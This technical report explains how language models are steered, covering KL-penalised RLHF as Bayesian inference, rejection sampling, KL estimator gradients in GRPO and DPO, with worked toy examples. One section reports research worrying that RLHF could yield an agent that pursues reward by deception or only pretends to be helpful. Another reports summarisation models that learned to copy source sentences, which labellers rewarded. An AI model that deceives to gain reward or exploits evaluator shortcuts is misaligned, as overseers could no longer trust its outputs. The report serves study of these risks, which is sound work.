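# Fine-tuning and decoding-time control of language models: KL-regularised training as variational inference, and the problem of hard constraints

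## Language models as probability distributions, and two ways to change them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of writing, which is called pretraining. They can then change what it writes in two ways. Fine-tuning continues the training, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Decoding-time control keeps the weights the same and changes the procedure that turns probabilities into text. The model before either change is called the base model, written π0.

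Further training can greatly change how a model continues a text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models continue the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been further trained on instructions and human preferences, answers in two sentences and then stops.

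### From next tokens to whole texts

A language model's input and output are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary holds roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). At each position, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Since an exponential is never zero, no token gets a probability of exactly zero.

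The probability of a whole text x, made of the tokens x1 to xT, is the product of the next-token probabilities:

π(x) = π(x1) · π(x2 | x1) · … · π(xT | x1, …, xT−1)

A model built this way is autoregressive. A special token marks the end of the text, so a single distribution can cover texts of different lengths. If there is a prompt, every factor also depends on it, but the formulas here omit it.

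A toy model writes two-word weather bulletins. Its first word is "rain" with probability 0.6 and "sun" with probability 0.4. After "rain" it writes "today" or "tomorrow" with probability 0.5 each. After "sun" it writes "today" with probability 0.9 and "tomorrow" with probability 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of the two words gives 0.30 for "rain today", 0.30 for "rain tomorrow", 0.36 for "sun today" and 0.04 for "sun tomorrow".

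Sampling from the model means drawing the first token according to its probability, appending it, and repeating until the text ends. Over many runs, "rain today" appears 30% of the time. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token at each step. In the toy model it starts with "rain" and produces a text with probability 0.30, although "sun today" has probability 0.36. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), identifies missing more probable texts in this way as the main drawback of greedy decoding.

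Other common settings reshape the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 0.5 squares each next-token probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which turns 0.6 and 0.4 into about 0.69 and 0.31. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Settings like these control how predictable the text is, without regard to its subject.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) points out that an autoregressive model is both a procedure for producing texts and a formula for the probability of any given text. We can write down formulas for many distributions without having a procedure for producing texts from them. Much of the work on controlling language models is an attempt to find such procedures.

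### KL divergence and its two directions

To say how far one distribution lies from another, the field uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σx P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

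Suppose the target is a model that writes half its replies formally and half informally, and the trained model writes formally 90% of the time. With natural logarithms:

KL(model‖target) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

KL(target‖model) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

The gap widens as the model becomes more one-sided. When 99% of its replies are formal, the two values are about 0.64 and 1.61. At 100%, the first is only 0.69 and the second is infinite, because the target still gives informal replies some probability and the model can no longer produce any.

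Now suppose the target is formal every time and the trained model is again formal 90% of the time. KL(target‖model) is only 0.11, but KL(model‖target) is infinite because the model puts a tenth of its probability where the target has none. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that forbidden texts create this situation. A standard model gives every text at least a little probability, so when the target rules some texts out, KL(model‖target) is infinite, while KL(target‖model) can be finite.

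In this report, reverse KL means KL(π‖target), with the trained model π first, and forward KL means KL(target‖π). Lambert uses the names this way, but usage varies, so the order of the arguments is a safer guide than the name. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the divergence with the trained model second "reverse". Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, call the divergence of a changed model from the original "forward" in one place and "reverse" in another.

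The order also determines where the data come from, because the average is over the first distribution. One can estimate reverse KL from texts the trained model writes, provided one can compute the target's probabilities at least up to a constant factor. Forward KL needs texts from the target, or texts from elsewhere weighted to correct for their origin. Pretraining minimises forward KL with the training corpus as the target. Aboulalaâ explains this by splitting the divergence into a constant that depends only on the corpus and the average of −log π(x) over the corpus. Minimising the divergence therefore means making the corpus as probable as possible.

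For whole texts, Tang and Munos give the divergence as the expected sum of the next-token divergences along texts drawn from the first model. A divergence of 0.01 per token therefore adds up to 5 over a text of 500 tokens.

Textbooks often describe forward KL as "mass-covering" and reverse KL as "mode-seeking", meaning that the fitted distribution may settle on one peak of the target and ignore the rest. This description holds when the target is fixed and the model is too simple to match it. It is a poorer guide to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty because, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out, the type and strength of the penalty also help to define the target.

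### Bayes' rule as reweighting

Bayes' rule is a way to revise a distribution in light of evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The revised distribution is called the posterior.

Suppose the toy weather model is the prior, and an editor approves "rain today" with probability 0.8, "rain tomorrow" with 0.2, and either of the "sun" bulletins with 0.5. The evidence is that the editor approved a bulletin. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.24, 0.06, 0.18 and 0.02, which sum to 0.50. Dividing by 0.50 gives posterior probabilities of 0.48, 0.12, 0.36 and 0.04. "Rain today" has become more probable and "rain tomorrow" less probable. The probabilities of the "sun" bulletins are unchanged because the editor approves each with probability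 0.5, which is also the overall probability of approval.

Training with a reward and a KL penalty has a target distribution of the same form. The base model is the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) replaces the likelihood, where r(x) is the reward for text x and β is the weight of the penalty. The next section gives the derivation.

The number 0.50 in the example is the partition function, Z. It is easy to compute for four texts, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^94 texts of just twenty tokens, which is too many to sum over. Z is not needed to compare the probabilities of two texts. Under the posterior, "rain today" is four times as probable as "rain tomorrow" because 0.24 is four times 0.06, whatever the value of Z. But Khalifa and colleagues note that knowing Z would still not be enough to produce samples.

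Writing the posterior as an autoregressive model requires new next-token probabilities, which depend on everything that might follow. In the toy case, the first word keeps its probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but the probability of "today" after "rain" rises from 0.5 to 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. Computing each of these numbers requires summing the posterior over all completions of a given beginning, which is easy for two words but infeasible for a page.

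### Fitting a distribution or drawing samples

Statisticians faced this difficulty long before language models existed, and they have two families of methods for it. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) compare them in *Variational Inference*.

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. One picks a family of distributions that are easy to compute with, searches it for the member closest to the posterior, usually in reverse KL, and uses the result in place of the posterior. This does not require knowing Z, because one can maximise the evidence lower bound, which equals the negative of the divergence plus the constant log Z.

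Sampling methods produce draws from the posterior without fitting anything. The simplest, rejection sampling, draws a bulletin from the base model in the weather example and keeps it with the probability that the editor would approve it. Half of all draws survive, and these follow the posterior exactly. When good draws are rare, rejection sampling discards nearly everything it generates. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead takes a random walk through texts. For instance, it can propose a new text at each step and accept or reject it according to a ratio of probabilities in which Z cancels. If the walk runs long enough, it visits texts in proportion to their posterior probability, but this can be very slow, and it is hard to tell when to stop.

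Blei and colleagues describe variational inference as generally faster and easier to scale, and Markov chain Monte Carlo as needing more computation but exact in the limit. They also say that variational inference generally underestimates the spread of the posterior because of its objective. For a language model, this spread is the variety of its output.

### Choosing a target, then approximating it

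The two families of inference methods correspond to the two ways of changing a language model. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) separate defining the distribution a model ought to have from approximating it or sampling from it. Fine-tuning with a reward and a KL penalty is variational inference, where the variational family is the set of autoregressive models the network can represent. Decoding-time methods correspond to sampling, and the simplest is to discard an unacceptable text and generate another. The correspondence is less exact for decoding methods that adjust one token at a time, since many of them sample from a distribution related to the posterior rather than from the posterior itself.

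The division helps diagnose faults. If a fine-tuned assistant still insults its users, the target may be at fault because the reward model scores insults highly, or the target may be sound and the training may have fallen short of it. Better optimisation fixes the second problem but makes the first worse. Khalifa and colleagues had already separated the two steps in their method, which computes an ideal distribution and then trains a model towards it. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, extends the view to pretraining. The steps are not wholly independent, though. Once the target gives some texts probability zero, reverse KL can no longer be used to measure fit, as with Dymetman's infinite divergence.

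Choosing between fine-tuning and decoding-time control is largely a matter of choosing when to do the extra computation. Fine-tuning a model with tens of billions of parameters takes substantial computing power, as Wang and colleagues note, and produces what *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) calls a static model, but generating each output afterwards takes no more computation than before. Decoding-time control adds computation to every output, but the operator can change it from one request to the next. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes one such method, decoding-time realignment, which imitates models trained at various values of β without a new training run for each. As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 100 texts from the base model meets a requirement, so that rejection sampling needs an average of 100 draws per output, and that fine-tuning raises the share to 1 in 2. If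 the training run takes as much computation as ten million draws, fine-tuning uses less computation overall after about 100,000 outputs. Kim and colleagues combine the two approaches by training a model first and then applying rejection sampling to its outputs.

### Preferences, proportions and hard constraints

The choice of method depends as much on what the model is required to do as on the resources each method needs. The table shows the toy weather model under three requirements.

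| Text | Base model | Editor's preference | Half mention sun | Never "tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain today | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| rain tomorrow | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0 |
| sun today | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| sun tomorrow | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 |

The editor's taste is a soft preference. The editor likes some texts more than others, and the model may get less approval than it could in order to stay close to the base model. Texts the editor dislikes become rarer but remain possible.

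A required proportion applies to the whole collection of outputs, so no single text can violate it. Khalifa and colleagues use the example of a model whose texts must all be about sports, with 50% of them mentioning a female character. They argue that maximising a reward for each text cannot enforce the 50%. If mentioning "sun" earns a reward, the model that maximises reward mentions it every time. In the table, the "sun" texts rise from 40% to 50% of the total, and the texts within each group keep their relative probabilities.

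A hard constraint is a yes-or-no rule that every output must satisfy. Many distributions satisfy the ban on "tomorrow", including one that always writes "sun today". The last column shows the filtered model, which gives forbidden texts probability zero and keeps the permitted ones in their original ratio of 0.30 to 0.36. Kim and colleagues take it as the ideal because, of all distributions that obey the rule, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, with the base model as the second argument. In this example, that divergence is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42, compared with 1.02 for the model that always writes "sun today".

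Although the ban applies to the second word, it lowers the probability of "rain" as the first word from 0.60 to 0.45, because half of the "rain" bulletins would have broken the rule, compared with only a tenth of the "sun" bulletins. To enforce the ban without otherwise distorting the distribution, a decoding method has to account for this when it chooses the first word. The problem with training is that fine-tuning alone, as Kim and colleagues observe, never brings the probability of a forbidden text to zero. Even a model that obeys a rule 99.9% of the time breaks it about a thousand times in a million outputs.

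## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as approximate Bayesian inference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to produce text that people prefer. People compare samples of the model's writing, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce text that the second model scores highly. A penalty of β times its KL divergence from the base model keeps the language model from changing too much. Because of this penalty, the optimal policy is the posterior introduced above.

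### From comparisons to a trained policy

The penalty is older than its use on large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, started from a small network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody. Tunes from such networks tend to wander. They rewarded a new network for following rules of music theory and kept a frozen copy of the original as a "prior policy". The new network maximised

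E[r(x)]/c − KL(π‖π0)

where E is the average over the sequences it generates and c controls how much the rules count. They used the same method to generate drug-like molecules. The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward but pays for deviating from a prior policy.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and took the reward from human judgement. In one task, the model had to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy way. It wrote four continuations of each passage, and a hired labeller picked the best.

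The researchers then trained a reward model, a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x). It predicts that the labeller will choose continuation b with probability

exp(r(xb)) / [exp(r(x1)) + exp(r(x2)) + exp(r(x3)) + exp(r(x4))]

Training raises the probability of the choices that labellers made. Adding the same constant to all four rewards does not change the value of this formula, so only differences between rewards matter. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on texts from the base model.

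In the last stage, the policy starts as a copy of the base model and writes continuations of its own. Each one earns

R(x) = r(x) − β · log( π(x)/π0(x) )

An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, then makes texts with a high R more probable. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own texts is the KL divergence, so the average of R is the objective

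J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π0)

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to preserve variety and partly to keep the policy among texts that the reward model could judge reliably. Labellers judged only the style of a continuation, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. In some runs they fixed β. In others they set a target divergence and let β rise by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and fall when it was below.

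With 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model to the base model 88% of the time for cheerful continuations and 86% of the time for vividly descriptive ones.

### Why reward alone is not enough

Without the KL penalty, the objective is the average reward, Σx π(x)·r(x). This average cannot exceed the highest reward of any text, and it equals that reward only if the policy assigns all its probability to texts that earn it. If a single text has the highest reward, the optimal policy generates that text every time.

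Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two better-known faults of reinforcement learning, poor exploration and a badly specified reward. Even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward, a policy would still put all its probability on the best text. They cite signs of collapse in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where maximising reward made outputs less fluent and less varied. They argue that the spread of a model's probabilities matters even in translation, where one might want only the single best output, because it also measures the model's uncertainty and because the most probable output is often poor.

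Jaques and colleagues also tried adding log π0(x) to the reward, which favours texts that are probable under the base model. They noted that with this term alone the optimal policy is still deterministic and always produces the sequence with the best combined score. The KL penalty also contains the term −β·log π(x), which spreads the probability out by favouring texts that the policy itself seldom generates.

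### Deriving the posterior

Korbak and colleagues take their derivation from a framework called control as inference, which Sergey Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial. The framework replaces the question of which action is best with a question about probabilities: supposing that the agent behaved optimally, what did it probably do? For texts, one attaches to each text x a yes-or-no variable O, the optimality variable, with

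p(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x)/β)

In the weather example, O = 1 would mean that the editor approved the bulletin. A probability cannot exceed 1, so r(x) must never be positive. If the reward has an upper limit, subtracting that limit from every reward meets this condition. Subtracting a constant c multiplies every exp(r(x)/β) by exp(−c/β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. It also lowers J by c for every policy, so the ranking of policies is unchanged. If texts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so finite rewards have an upper limit.

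With the base model as the prior, Bayes' rule gives

p(x | O = 1) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z = π*(x)

where Z = Σx π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) is the overall probability that O = 1. To connect this posterior to the training objective, take the logarithm of Z, then multiply and divide each term by π(x), the policy's own probability:

log Z = log Σx π(x) · [ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / π(x) ]

The sum is now an average, over texts from the policy, of the quantity in square brackets. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the curve of the logarithm bends downwards. Therefore

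log Z ≥ Σx π(x) · log[ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / π(x) ] = E[r(x)]/β − KL(π‖π0) = J(π)/β

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and the RLHF objective is β times this bound.

The size of the gap follows from the definition of the target. Since π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) equals Z·π*(x), one can substitute the latter into the middle expression, which becomes log Z − KL(π‖π*). Multiplying by β gives

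J(π) = β · [ log Z − KL(π‖π*) ]

Z does not depend on the policy, so maximising J is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence to the posterior. J is highest at π = π*, where the divergence is zero.

A yes-or-no rule fits the same scheme. For a ban on cursing, the filtered model is π0(x)·b(x)/Z, where b(x) is 1 if the text contains no curse and 0 otherwise. Korbak and colleagues' paper and Korbak's thesis both print these two values the other way round, which would give a model that curses in every text. The corresponding reward is log b(x), which is 0 for permitted texts and minus infinity for forbidden ones.

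### An example with four replies

Suppose the base model has four possible replies to a prompt, A to D, and the rarest earns the highest reward.

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Base × exp(reward) | Posterior, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.146 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.238 | 0.071 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 1.108 | 0.323 | 0.264 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 1.004 | 0.293 | 0.649 |

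At β = 1 the products in the fourth column sum to Z ≈ 3.43, and dividing them by Z gives the posterior. The base model has an average reward of 0.75 and no penalty, so its J is 0.75. A policy that always gives reply D has a reward of 3 and a penalty of ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so its J is 0.004. The posterior has an average reward of 1.763 and a penalty of 0.531, so its J is 1.232, which equals ln Z, as the identity requires. The other two policies fall short of this value by 0.482 and 1.228, which are their KL divergences to the posterior.

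The policy with the highest reward is therefore the worst of the three. If the objective added log π0(x) to the reward but left out −log π(x), the optimal policy would always give reply C, the most probable reply under the posterior.

Subtracting 3 from every reward gives the optimality variable probabilities p(O = 1 | x) of about 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and lowers Z to 0.17. One could then sample from the posterior by drawing replies from the base model and keeping each with its probability p(O = 1 | x). This keeps every D and about one A in twenty, and discards 83% of all draws.

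Halving β squares every factor exp(r(x)/β), which raises D's probability to 0.65. As β approaches zero, D's probability approaches one. A small β therefore reduces the variety of outputs even if training reaches its target exactly.

### What training only approximates

The identity for J holds exactly for every policy and every positive β. Training may still fail to reach π*, because the network may be unable to represent the next-token probabilities that π* requires, and the optimiser works from a limited number of noisy samples. Each prompt also has its own posterior and Z, and J averages over the training prompts, so a high J does not guarantee that the policy is close to the posterior on prompts unlike those in training.

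Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall in a case where they knew the reward. They fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter model to write text that a sentiment classifier would rate as positive. They estimated the ideal policy's performance by drawing many continuations from the base model and weighting each by exp(r(x)/β). After two million training samples, the length of their main runs, the trained policies achieved clearly less reward than the ideal policy at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at large divergences, because the base model too rarely produces the texts that the ideal policy would generate there.

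### Is a reward evidence?

For some rewards, exp(r(x)/β) is strictly a likelihood. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that text x is inoffensive. At β = 1, the posterior is then the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest designing rewards this way, by asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward.

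Other rewards fit the Bayesian interpretation less closely. If the reward is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for texts without it, the target multiplies the odds of the property by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. Texts without the property become less likely, but their probability never reaches zero.

At β = 1, the target distribution for a reward model trained on comparisons is π0(x)·exp(r(x))/Z. If a labeller read a vast number of base-model replies to one prompt and picked one with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, the pick would follow this distribution. The target has this meaning even though the reward model does not estimate the probability that a text is good.

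Although the update has the form of Bayes' rule, developers usually tune its strength through β rather than choosing β on such grounds. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts, with rewards rescaled to a variance of 1. At β = 0.1, a reward one standard deviation higher multiplies a summary's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000. The human judgements behind these rewards were much less decisive. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Disagreement would normally shrink the differences between learned rewards and so weaken the update, but rescaling the rewards to a fixed variance removes this effect.

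Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF is better described as Bayesian inference than as reinforcement learning. They point out that maximising reward without a divergence penalty leads to collapse, whereas minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning works well, as in the method of Khalifa and colleagues. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence. Korbak's thesis adds that the penalised reward R(x) contains the policy's own probabilities, so the reward for a given text changes during training, unlike in a standard reinforcement learning problem. The identity for J holds in both directions, so it does not favour either description.

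The Bayesian description is less attractive to someone who wants a model to make decisions. An assistant that recommends a treatment should give its best recommendation every time, not sample from a range of plausible ones. If variety is useful, the reward can include it. For example, a reward for solving a problem that earlier attempts failed to solve already favours new approaches. On this view, closeness to internet text has no value of its own, and the KL penalty is a practical device that keeps the policy exploring and slows its movement away from texts the reward model can judge.

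Korbak's thesis answers a similar objection by arguing that nobody can be certain of having the right reward, and that human writing holds a wealth of information about human preferences. The summarisation experiment by Ziegler and colleagues supports the concern about rewards. Their models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers still preferred the results to summaries written by people, in 96% and 84% of comparisons respectively. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The KL penalty did not prevent the copying, so staying close to the base model offers limited protection at the penalty strengths developers use.

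The Bayesian description also needs care when a model interacts with something outside itself. If a text includes results from a search engine, conditioning the whole text on a high reward makes favourable search results more probable, but training the policy cannot change what the search engine returns.

### Conditioned predictor or agent

Hubinger and colleagues use the Bayesian result to ask what kind of system RLHF produces. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor that estimates how a document would continue in the world that produced its training data. A prompt conditions the prediction on certain words having appeared. RLHF might add conditions that are hard to put in a prompt, such as the text meeting some criterion. They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. They worry that training could instead turn the predictor into an agent that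 pursues high reward, possibly by deception, in which case choosing a safe condition would not make the agent safe.

They describe two ways this could happen. A good predictor of human writing has to model people who pursue goals, and training might repurpose that mechanism to choose the model's own outputs. Alternatively, the condition implied by the reward might be so complicated that training more easily finds a simple agent that works out for itself what will earn reward. They expect a KL penalty to help against the first, because the model must remain able to make its original predictions.

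The identity for J doesn't show whether a network is a predictor or an agent, because it concerns only the probabilities of texts. Two networks that assign the same probabilities on the training prompts have the same J, whatever they compute internally, but they could still behave differently on prompts that training never covered.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine which condition the model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model rewarded for being helpful, which might predict the words of either a very helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful. They also note that RLHF models often lose variety in ways that the Bayesian theory does not predict. That evidence is hard to weigh without knowing β, since reply D in the example reaches 65% at β = 0.5 even when training works as intended.

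### Early stopping and recipes without a penalty

Some developers omit the penalty and instead stop training when the KL divergence reaches a limit. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues (2022) in which training with a penalty achieved a higher reward-model score than early stopping at the same divergence, but no higher true reward. They infer that the choice may matter little in practice, though they do not believe the formal result covers early stopping.

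In one idealised case, early stopping does reach the same posteriors. Suppose training makes each text's probability grow at a relative rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. After time t, the policy is proportional to π0(x)·exp(t·r(x)), which is the target for β = 1/t, so stopping earlier has the same effect as choosing a larger β. In a real network, changing the weights alters the probabilities of many texts at once and the samples are noisy, so training follows a different path.

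Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain a regularity found by Bai and colleagues (2022), that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π0). The formula for the target partly explains this. If the rewards of base-model texts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average reward under the target exceeds that of the base model by exactly σ·√(2·KL), for every β. For the four replies, the gain in average reward divided by the square root of the divergence is nearly constant, at 1.39 for β = 1 and 1.40 for β = 0.5. But this calculation applies only to the targets for different values of β, and does not explain why a policy partway through training, which may not match any of them, should follow the same curve.

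Some recent recipes for training on mathematics and code set β to zero, because a program can check the answers and there is no learned reward model whose errors the model could exploit. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes one such recipe, DAPO, whose developers dropped the penalty to let the model explore further and to save memory. In the paper's own experiments on mathematics, smaller values of β gave higher scores, and on a code-reasoning task the run without a penalty did best.

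At β = 0, the formula for the posterior no longer applies. Every policy that generates only top-scoring texts is optimal, and the base model matters only as the starting point for training. The success of these recipes also weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that the divergence accounts for the results of RLHF, because maximising reward without it can evidently produce a useful model, at least if training stops before collapse.

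### Whether training code follows the stated objective

Even when β is positive, the training code may not be maximising J. The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible texts, so the code estimates it from samples. For a text x drawn from the policy, let ρ = π0(x)/π(x). There are three common estimates:

K1 = −log ρ

K2 = (log ρ)² / 2

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The estimators K1 and K3 give the correct divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. K2 is slightly biased.

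Training requires the gradient of the divergence, the direction in which changing the weights increases it fastest. Changing the weights alters both the log ratio for each text and which texts the policy writes. Automatically differentiating an estimate of the divergence in the loss function accounts only for the change in the log ratio. Tang and Munos show that an estimate with the right average can therefore have the wrong gradient.

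When K1 is used in the loss, its average gradient is zero. Probabilities sum to one, so the gradient of log π(x) averages to zero over texts sampled from the policy, and the penalty adds only noise. The average gradient of K3 is that of the forward KL, KL(π0‖π). K2 is a biased estimator of the reverse KL, KL(π‖π0), but its average gradient is correct.

The other option is to subtract the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did with K1. The reinforcement learning algorithm then accounts for how updating the policy changes the text it generates. For K1, this gives the whole gradient of the KL penalty, because the remaining term, the gradient of the estimate itself, averages to zero.

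K3 in the loss became common through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each reply against other replies to the same prompt. Tang and Munos derive the policy it would converge to if each reply were a single choice:

π(x) = β · π0(x) / (λ − r(x))

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the four replies at β = 1, λ is about 3.09 and the probabilities are roughly 0.16, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.56. This policy gives reply D almost twice the probability that the posterior does, and gives B and C less. It scores about 1.05 on the objective that the developers meant to maximise, compared with 1.232 for the posterior.

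Code usually computes the penalty one token at a time, and a loss built this way also ignores each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens. Tang and Munos found that these errors mattered little when the policy stayed near the base model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, using K2 or K3 in the loss gave similar rewards at a given divergence. The errors mattered much more when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. K3 made little progress, K2 reduced the divergence steadily, and accounting for later tokens reduced it faster still.

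Shah and colleagues tested the effect on finished models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with K1 or K3 in either the reward or the loss and with β between 0.05 and 1. In these runs, every update used fresh samples from the current policy.

| Estimate and place | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | that of the stated objective | stable, highest scores |
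| K1 in the loss | zero | unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | forward KL, token by token | stable, lower scores |

At β = 0.05, both models scored higher with K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, than with K3 in the loss. Qwen's scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which neither model had trained on. Llama's were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the sciences. Shah and colleagues could not explain the difference in scores. They found that K1 in the reward left the policy with lower entropy (less varied output), so the better scores did not come from preserving more of the base model's variety.

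They also tested asynchronous training, which saves time by learning from text generated by slightly older versions of the policy. None of the four arrangements gives the right gradient then, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still kept training stable on a number puzzle where runs without a penalty became unstable. A penalty may therefore be worth using in asynchronous training even where it lowers scores in ordinary training.

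Developers can correct the gradient in several ways when the samples come from the current policy. Shah and colleagues show that adding the same estimate to both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient for both K1 and K3. They also list the settings in three popular training libraries that put K1 in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid that has K3's value and K2's gradient.

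*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that nearly every implementation of GRPO still got this gradient wrong in late 2026. It advises developers to put the penalty in the reward and to record which estimate they used and where. Without that record, readers cannot tell from a published value of β which distribution the model was approaching.

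## Direct preference optimisation: the same target without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the KL-penalised objective of RLHF. Like RLHF, it uses pairs of replies to a prompt, with a label for the reply that a person preferred. Training is ordinary supervised learning on these pairs, so the policy does not need to generate text during training. Under certain conditions, the best possible policy is the posterior π* of the previous section.

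### Solving the posterior for the reward

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns rewards into probabilities of choice. It gives the probability that a person prefers text a to text b as

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function. This is the two-option case of the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used for choices among four continuations. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

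RLHF goes from a reward to the policy it implies, and DPO goes the other way. Taking the logarithm of π*(x) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z and rearranging gives

r(x) = β · log( π*(x)/π0(x) ) + β · log Z

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt. It therefore cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

r(a) − r(b) = β · log( π*(a)/π0(a) ) − β · log( π*(b)/π0(b) )

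Inserting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model expresses the probability of each human choice through π* and π0 alone. DPO puts the trained policy π in the place of π* and fits it by maximum likelihood. For a pair in which a person preferred xw to xl, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · log( π(xw)/π0(xw) ) − β · log( π(xl)/π0(xl) ) )

Training minimises the average of L over all pairs. The policy's implicit reward for x is β·log(π(x)/π0(x)). Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function takes this form for some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. These constants do not affect the choices or the posterior.

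We can check this with the four replies from the previous section. For D and A at β = 1, the difference log(0.293/0.05) − log(0.146/0.5) is 1.77 + 1.23 = 3.00, which is the gap between their rewards of 3 and 0. At β = 0.5, the two log ratios differ by 6, and multiplying by β gives 3 again.

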